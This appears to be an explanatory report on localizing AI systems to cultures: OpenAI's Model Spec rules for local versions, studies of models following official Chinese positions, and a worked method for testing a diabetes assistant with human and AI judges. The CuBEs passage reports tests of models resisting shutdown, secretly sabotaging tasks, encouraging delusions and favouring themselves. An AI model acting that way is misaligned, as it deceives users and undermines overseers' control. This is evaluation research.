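OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, applies wherever the company deploys them. Its policy *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) sets rules on how far a local version may differ from the global one. At the time, OpenAI was piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporated the local curriculum.

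| Matter | OpenAI's rule for local versions |
|---|---|
| Language, accent and tone | May vary |
| Cultural norms and values | Local versions should reflect them |
| Local law | Systems should respect it, but ChatGPT must state in each response what type of content it left out for legal reasons, and why |
| Facts | ChatGPT may not change their substance or balance |
| Safety-critical information | ChatGPT should give people everywhere easy access to it |
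| Severe harms, such as violence, persecution and mass surveillance | OpenAI will not allow its models to enable them anywhere |
| Manipulation, targeted exclusion and the erosion of civic participation | OpenAI will not allow these uses anywhere |

The rules on facts, safety information and disclosure cover products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, but not services that a ministry or another company builds on an OpenAI model. The bans on severe harm and manipulation apply to both.

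Under these rules, a local ChatGPT could answer the woman in suitably formal language, explain her country's law on supporting parents, and report that most people there expect care at home. It could not hide evidence that caring for a relative can damage the carer's health. It is less clear whether it could tell her that she has a duty to her parents. OpenAI wants local systems to reflect cultural values, and its rule about substance and balance concerns facts. A duty to parents is not an ordinary fact, so the rule may not cover it.

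OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version as guidance organised around underlying values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists these as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms, and OpenAI added default behaviours for following social norms and for supporting people's ability to make their own choices. These defaults can conflict, for example in some families where the norm is that a daughter does not make her own choices.

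In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the two versions of the Spec similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they give little guidance on difficult cases. The Spec is also evidence only of how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and OpenAI admits that they do not yet fully reflect it (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

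Anthropic also guides its models with written principles, which it calls a constitution. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes OpenAI's revision as echoing that approach. Even with these principles, Claude's tone varies between languages, as Anthropic's own analysis showed. OpenAI's standard would allow that variation, but not a difference in which facts people learn.

### Values that a state imposes

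Some local values come from a government. A norm about caring for parents develops from how people live, and they can argue about it, whereas a ban on criticising the authorities limits debate. Many citizens may sincerely agree with the official view, but the law would require the same answers from an AI system even if they did not, so obeying it is not cultural alignment. Surveys cannot fully separate values imposed by a government from those people developed themselves, because people may hide their dissent from an interviewer or never encounter the opposing case. Democracies also restrict speech (Germany, for example, bans Holocaust denial), but their citizens can openly oppose the restrictions and vote to change them.

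*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), published in October by the testing company Vals AI, measured how far models follow official Chinese positions. Ozerov asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China in several languages. An answer had a "pro-China lean" if it agreed with official positions, described the government in terms a Western liberal democrat would consider positive, or favoured government authority on a question about what should happen. Scores ran from −1 to 1.

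Chinese companies have to follow content rules, some of them political, but their models do not always repeat the official line. When asked whether China violates human rights, one of them, GLM-5.3 Flash, answered yes and cited documentation by the United Nations, journalists and researchers. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused but often endorsed official positions, which users may find harder to notice than a refusal.

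Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences between languages were much larger in Chinese models. Simplified characters, which people use in mainland China, also drew slightly more favourable answers than the traditional characters common in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Telling Chinese models that they were working in the United States generally made their answers less favourable to China.

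Ozerov notes that the language effect agrees with Waight and colleagues (2026), who found that models tend to favour a country with low press freedom more when people ask in that country's language. This is probably because models learn a language partly from text that its governments allow people to publish. If so, an American developer that used language as a proxy for culture could import a state's censorship without any government asking it to.

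Under the study's definition of a lean, an accurate statement that reflects well on the government could count as pro-China. Ozerov scored every mixed answer 0, so a 0 does not prove neutrality. Requiring yes-or-no answers also sometimes changed the results substantially. The study is therefore better evidence of how a model's answers shift with language and setting than of how biased any one model is.

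In some routine tasks, models including OpenAI's latest image model also inserted official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. Someone preparing a map or a customer list could pass such wording on without noticing. Some developers have retrained Qwen models to reduce their lean towards official positions, but traces can still appear. Chinese models typically showed less of this lean when they ran inside software for coding agents.

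A developer that has to obey a censorship law can still avoid presenting the official position as the local culture. It can attribute the position to the government and decline to answer when the law would require a false answer. If OpenAI kept its promise to announce each legal omission, users would at least know that an answer is incomplete. If a law forbids even that notice, the developer has to decide whether to offer the service there.

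## Writing down a cultural goal and testing whether it is met

OpenAI's requirement that local versions reflect cultural norms and values is too vague to test, because two people could read the same reply and disagree about whether it complied. For a goal to be testable, someone outside the company must be able to tell from it what to collect, whom to ask and what result would count as failure. Writing such a goal takes seven steps:

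1. Name the use and the audience.
2. Choose the goal.
3. State what may vary between communities and what may not.
4. Choose indicators, which are things an observer can check in the system's replies.
5. Pick the raters.
6. Set a threshold for each community.
7. State what the test leaves out.

Suppose a regional health department wants an assistant that answers text messages from adults with type 2 diabetes. The region has two language communities, and the larger one sends 80% of the messages. In the smaller one, many people fast during the day for several weeks a year, drink a herbal tea that they believe lowers blood sugar, and address older people by a title. The department first writes its goal as "The assistant will be culturally competent."

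### From a concept to a score

Dev and colleagues turn a phrase like that into a number using four levels of measurement that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier set out in 2001. The background concept is everything people mean by a term, including meanings that conflict. The systematized concept is the one definition the testers adopt. Indicators are observable signs of that concept, and scores are the results for particular cases.

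| Level | Google's framework | The health assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | All the things people call cultural intelligence | All the things people call culturally competent health advice |
| Systematized concept | Detecting when culture matters, identifying the culture and responding well | Giving suitable advice and adapting it when a user adds information about their life |
| Indicator | Whether the model applies New York customs when asked about tipping a driver in Manhattan | Whether the advice changes once a user mentions the fast |
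| Score | A mark for each response | Pass or fail for each conversation |

Separating the levels helps testers identify what went wrong. Suppose the assistant scores 95% on a quiz about the smaller community's festivals, but users there still complain. The scores may be accurate, but the quiz is a bad indicator because knowing about festivals is a small part of giving good diabetes advice, and adding more questions wouldn't change that. More questions also wouldn't help if two raters mark the same conversation differently, since they may have unclear instructions or different definitions in mind.

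### Use, goal and limits

The department decides that the assistant will answer questions about food, exercise, medicines and appointments, and will refer anyone who asks for a diagnosis or a change of dose to a nurse. Its users include people who write on behalf of a parent. As with other forms of localization, the system needs only the knowledge that its use requires. This includes knowledge of the fast, but weddings matter only as occasions when people eat a lot.

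Nejadgholi and colleagues advise evaluators to decide which capability a task requires before they design a test. The health assistant needs cultural competence, because a user may mention halfway through a conversation that they are fasting. The department has no reason to aim for agreement with the community's values, because a model could share the majority's opinions on religion and family and still give bad advice about insulin. Scores on surveys of values can also change with the order of the answer options.

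The language, forms of address and example foods may vary between the communities, but the medical facts, the urgency of warnings and the patient's right to privacy must stay the same. Both parts of this rule apply to the herbal tea, so the assistant should discuss the tea respectfully and ask how much the person drinks, but it must say in either language that the tea does not replace medicine.

Dev and colleagues point out that writing norms down lets a developer choose openly which ones to follow and which to override. If sons in the smaller community usually make medical decisions for their mothers, the assistant can be courteous to a son who writes in but must not reveal his mother's test results without her consent.

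Testers can also use these limits to write test cases. For example, they can describe signs of low blood sugar, such as shaking and sweating, in both languages and check that the assistant gives equally urgent advice.

### Choosing indicators

Dev and colleagues divide indicators into two types. Knowledge-based indicators compare a reply with a source outside the model. For example, a dietitian's table can show whether the assistant gave the right carbohydrate content for a local dish. Perception-based indicators depend on people's judgement, such as whether an older patient would find a reply respectful.

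The wording of the test messages also affects what they measure. A diagnostic prompt tests one piece of knowledge directly, as in "What do people here eat when they break the fast?" A naturalistic prompt describes a situation without saying which cultural knowledge is relevant, as in "My mother-in-law is cooking tonight and I can't refuse." If an assistant passes diagnostic prompts but fails naturalistic ones, it has the knowledge and does not apply it.

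*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* sets out 15 rules for writing its questions about Portugal. Each question should leave out the country's name, sound like casual conversation, and have one short answer that differs from the one people would give in other countries with the same language. These rules suit the health assistant, since patients rarely explain where they live. But the rules also favor questions that leading chatbots get wrong. This makes it easier to tell models apart, but the score then doesn't measure how often an ordinary user gets a wrong answer.

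To test competence, Nejadgholi and colleagues suggest introducing a cultural cue after the system's first reply. A patient might ask when to take a morning tablet, receive the standard advice to take it with breakfast, and then mention fasting. Raters would check whether the assistant uses this information, corrects its breakfast advice without being asked, and remembers the fast later in the conversation. The test also needs questions to which culture is irrelevant, such as how cold to keep insulin, and the assistant fails if it brings up fasting in response to them.

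Using software to compare each reply with a reference answer would be a poor way to evaluate these conversations. Dev and colleagues explain that a reply can be almost identical to the reference answer and still fail because of one wrong honorific, while two quite different replies may both be good.

Raters also need to know what kinds of failure to look for. *Toward Cultural Alignment* provides a list from a closely related use, illustrated stories about living with diabetes. Nineteen people from five African communities discussed what was wrong with the stories, and the researchers grouped their complaints into eight kinds:

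- **Substitution:** sadza, a Zimbabwean food, appeared in stories about three communities in Kenya and South Africa.
- **Hallucination:** one story presented *umxhentso*, a traditional Xhosa dance, as something to eat.
- **Wrong language variety:** stories for readers in Mozambique used Brazilian-sounding Portuguese.
- **Norm violation:** a patient wore a hat in hospital, which a Mozambican participant considered disrespectful.
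- **Forced insertion:** a Kikuyu name appeared in a story whose other details came from elsewhere.
- **Conflict between text and image:** the picture and the words suggested different places or customs.
- **Stereotyping:** the same few images represented a whole community.
- **Omission:** a story contained no mistakes, but could have been about anyone.

Raters can easily overlook the omission of local detail because nothing on the page is wrong. Whether the omission counts as a failure depends on the use. A story without local detail may bore its readers, but a plain message about storing insulin doesn't need any.

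### Choosing raters

The department needs both clinicians to check the medical content and members of each community to judge whether the advice suits them, because neither group can do the other's job. *Toward Cultural Alignment* warns that cultural fit is not evidence of medical safety.

The people who rated those stories identified with the community, had lived in its region and regularly used its language. They had an hour of instruction, spent a week practising on 20 stories and discussed their disagreements before each rated 40 more. Agreement on the overall score still varied widely. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.81 among the Hausa raters and 0.33 among the Xichangana raters in Mozambique. The Xichangana raters gave nearly every story a low score but disagreed about which were worse.

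Several people should therefore rate each conversation, and the department should keep their separate ratings as well as the majority view. It should also recruit raters who resemble its patients, because students may not notice a form of address that a 70-year-old would find rude.

### Using one model to grade another

Human ratings take time, so developers often give a language model the conversation and the scoring rules and have it grade the replies. Dev and colleagues describe these automated judges as a compromise that makes large tests practical. They also warn of circularity, because a judge trained on similar text may miss the same things as the model it is grading.

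*JuICE* (2026) tests whether judges notice the cultural and language errors that local people notice. Two native speakers marked errors in each of 1,050 texts (stories, lists of ideas and advice) about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia or Bangladesh. Two AI models also marked possible errors, and the researchers kept only the ones human checkers agreed with. One story used jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although many Indonesians associate it with funerals. In another, a character in Bangladesh goes to a coffee shop, though local readers would expect a roadside tea stall.

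The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the errors in the final set, and 46% of the passages it marked were real errors. No judge found more than 48% of the errors that people had marked themselves. Judges were best at finding obvious language mistakes and factual errors. The six leading judges found only 19% to 31% of the cases where a reply left out essential cultural context.

Some of the judges' false alarms may have been real errors that the annotators missed or disagreed about. But a judge that misses half of what local people notice will make a system look better than it is. Giving one judge definitions and examples of each kind of error raised the share of errors it found only from 34% to 39%, and more of its alarms were false.

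An AI judge may miss weak cultural content when a response is fluent. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, a human annotator and a Gemini model scored 1,238 responses. They agreed closely on the quality of the Igbo, with a weighted kappa of 0.83, but much less on the accuracy of the cultural content, where it was 0.11. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The weighted version penalises large disagreements more.) The annotator's average score for cultural accuracy was 0.05 out of 2, and Gemini's was 0.57.

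A judge that is reliable for one community can also be unreliable for another. *Toward Cultural Alignment* compared five judges' scores with those of human raters on a scale from 0 to 100. All five judges ranked the Luo stories much as Luo people did, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.89. For Xhosa stories the correlations were 0.26 to 0.40, too weak to distinguish from chance. The judges scored the Xichangana stories 35 to 45 points higher than the human raters did, and two judges scored the Kikuyu stories about 15 points lower. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes an earlier study in which judges agreed with people much less in Bengali and Odia than in other languages.

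The bias runs in both directions, so no single correction would fix it. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers of ten African languages mostly gave an AI tutor's answers higher scores than the judge did.

### What CuBEs found

The studies above ask whether a judge notices mistakes about a culture. Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, ask whether cultural context changes how models behave, and whether a judge can assess that behaviour for people in different countries. They tested six risky behaviours:

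- resisting shutdown or modification
- encouraging a user's delusions
- secretly carrying out a harmful task on instruction
- political bias
- favouring its own work or interests when it is supposed to judge neutrally
- implying stereotypes without stating them

Ayad and colleagues adapted Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which AI agents write a scenario, play the user and score the conversation from 1 (the behaviour being tested is absent) to 10 (it is strongly present). They set scenarios about work, health and family in 12 countries, including Nigeria, Pakistan, Germany and the United States. They ran these on 13 models and compared the scores with those from scenarios that specified no culture. All the conversations were in English.

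Some scores changed greatly when the scenarios specified a culture. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average for political bias fell from 8.78 in the general scenarios to 2.72 across the 12 countries. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, rose from 4.67 to 8.31 on secret sabotage. A developer who had tested only the general scenarios would have overestimated political bias in Claude and underestimated secret sabotage in Kimi.

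Ayad and colleagues conclude that tests without cultural context do not adequately predict behaviour in particular places. The biggest gaps support this, but they are not typical. Only 14 of the 78 combinations of model and behaviour had a gap whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, though chance alone would produce about four. Each country's average comes from only nine conversations, so the differences between countries are uncertain.

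Adding a country also changed what the scenarios were about. The general political bias tests dealt with American conservatives and progressives, while those set in non-Western countries raised issues such as religion and colonialism. Claude may be more even-handed on those issues, or the new scenarios may have put less pressure on it. Either way, the health department cannot assume that a general safety test covers its two communities.

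The study's work on judges is more useful to the department. An AI model wrote 31 short cases for each country, and five people from that country labelled whether the AI in each case showed the behaviour, partly showed it or did not. In total, 60 people produced 1,860 labels. In a Filipino case, someone blames an illness on *usog*, a folk belief that a stranger's greeting or glance can make a person ill. The AI rejects this and names medical causes first, but agrees to record the stranger's visit alongside the symptoms. Annotators had to decide whether that practical help encouraged a delusion.

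Annotators in all 12 countries were generally lenient about delusions. Those from Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter than the rest about stereotyping. The majority labels from all 12 countries agreed on only one of the 11 underlying questions.

The team then had four models label the same cases and chose Gemini 3 Flash as its judge, partly because of cost. Gemini 3 Flash matched the majority of the country's annotators in 67.7% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.631. Claude Opus 4.5, which is far more expensive, had a kappa of 0.633.

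The judges' labels also varied less from country to country than people's did, because the judges tended towards the most common view overall. If Nigerians consider a remark a stereotype but most other people do not, a judge will probably label it as the majority would, so the tested model will get a better score for Nigeria than Nigerians would give it.

It is hard to say how much of the variation in people's labels comes from culture. Each country's annotators saw different cases, so a stricter label could mean that the AI's reply was worse. Annotators from the same country also often disagreed, with kappa ranging from 0.54 in Nigeria to 0.10 in France, and with only five annotators, one different person could change the majority. The judges did best where people agreed, so some of their apparent errors were on cases with no settled answer.

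Gemini 3 Flash understates differences between countries, and it also scored the main experiment, which measured those differences. It simulated the users too, so any blind spot it has could affect both the questions and the scores.

### Checking the judge

The health department can still use an automated judge if it first compares the judge's ratings with those of people from each community separately. The department should find out whether the judge ranks replies as they do, and whether it is consistently too generous or too harsh. The most important figure is how often the judge fails a conversation that people have failed.

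The percentage of ratings on which people and an LLM judge agree can be misleading. If people approve 95 of 100 replies and the judge approves all 100, they agree 95% of the time, but the judge has missed every failure. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found similarly inflated agreement between judges when one label was much more common than the others. Agreement between judges was particularly weak on cultural sensitivity, so a panel of several models cannot replace local people as raters.

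If the judge passes this check for the larger community but not for the smaller one, people should rate all of the smaller community's test conversations. A health department should be able to afford a few hundred ratings. The final round of 1,860 human labels for CuBEs cost about $3,000, or $1.60 each, though rating a full medical conversation takes longer than labelling a short case.

### Thresholds for each community

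Suppose the department requires 90% of conversations to pass and tests 250 of them, divided in the same proportions as its real messages.

| | Larger community | Smaller community | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of messages | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Conversations tested | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Conversations passed | 194 | 31 | 225 |
| Pass rate | 97% | 62% | 90% |

The assistant meets the overall target although it fails the smaller community in 38% of conversations. The overall rate is an average weighted by traffic: 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 62% = 90%. The smaller a community is, the less its failures affect this figure.

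The 62% is also imprecise because it comes from only 50 conversations. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives:

Margin = 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.13

The true pass rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 75%. The department can conclude from this that the smaller community gets worse help, but it can't tell whether the assistant fails in a quarter or half of that community's conversations. With 200 conversations, the margin of error would be about 7 points, so the department should test 200 from each community, even though one sends far fewer messages.

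The department could then require at least 170 of the 200 conversations in each community to pass. That rate of 85% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the department could be fairly confident that the true rate was at least 80%. It should choose this threshold with people from both communities before anyone sees the results, because it is tempting to lower a threshold that the system has just missed.

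Dangerous errors, such as telling a fasting patient to ignore signs of low blood sugar, need a separate limit. Otherwise, hundreds of polite replies could make up for one that puts someone in hospital. The department might allow none in the test. But even if 200 conversations contain no dangerous error, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, so nurses would have to keep checking samples of real conversations after launch.

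Dev and colleagues doubt that one number can describe a system's cultural intelligence. They suggest putting different results on a common scale, such as the expected number of errors per 100 requests. The health department could then report separate rates for medical errors, disrespectful replies and failures to adapt, so its staff would know what to fix.

### What the test leaves out

Even if the assistant passes in both communities, the test will not show that patients eat better or take their medicine correctly, because raters judged only the replies. It also does not cover people who cannot send text messages, visitors from other communities or customs that none of the raters knew about. The result applies only to the version tested, so the department should repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes.

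The department should publish these limits next to the scores. Dev and colleagues warn that users may treat a high cultural intelligence score as a promise that a system is safe. A patient who reads that the assistant "passed its cultural test" might trust its medical advice more than the evidence justifies.

### Checking a published claim

The department may prefer to buy a system that someone else has tested, and would then have to judge claims about how well it performs. *AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026), for example, reports that models with cultural training "reduce cultural failures by 18%".

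The 18% figure comes from comparing CulturePark, a model trained on cultural material, with Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model. CulturePark failed on 36.4% of prompts and Qwen3-8B on 54.9%. The difference is 18.5 percentage points, or about a third fewer failures, so "18%" understates the relative improvement. The gap also depends on which model CulturePark is compared with, ranging from 13.2 to 21.5 points across the five general models.

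Kashyap and colleagues defined failure themselves. A reply fails if it stereotypes a group, treats a varied culture as uniform, applies a norm in the wrong setting, or is so cautious that it says little about the culture. These categories are sensible but can conflict. The paper gives an example of a good reply to the question of whether alcohol should be served at all family gatherings: practices vary, and people should consider cultural, religious and personal preferences. A strict rater could fail that reply for being vague.

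The dataset has 1,500 English prompts, some from an existing collection and some written by an AI model. Just over half are in two categories about festivals, while opera and historical sites have one prompt each. The team reserved 150 prompts (10%) for testing, which would give each failure rate a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

Kashyap and colleagues do not state who or what decided that a reply had failed. Their other scores came from automated judges. In the only human check they describe, three language technology researchers compared their own topic labels for 100 prompts with a model's.

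The study reports its results by type of failure, not by community, so readers can't tell which communities, if any, would get better help. It supports the narrower claim that replies from models with cultural training were less often labelled as failures on one set of English prompts, but it gives the health department no evidence about either of its communities.

### Warning signs

A buyer, journalist or regulator should be sceptical of a claim that a system is culturally competent or aligned if any of these apply:

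- The claim does not define the term or name a community. "Works across cultures" cannot be tested.
- There is one overall score, with no pass rate or number of test cases for each group.
- The evidence for good conversation is a quiz, or a set of single replies in which the user never adds or corrects anything.
- Every question names the country, so the test cannot show what happens when a user does not.
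- Every test case rewards a cultural reference, so a system that brings up culture needlessly would also score well.
- The same model, or models from one company, wrote the questions and graded the answers.
- The developer checked an automated judge against people only in English, or reported only an average across languages.
- The raters are "native speakers" of unknown age, region and background, or are all students.
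- An improvement is given as a percentage without the original failure rate or the name of the system used for comparison.
- A ranking of countries rests on a handful of conversations in each.
- The developer set the pass mark after seeing the results, or tested an earlier version of the system.
- The claim does not mention anything that the test left out.
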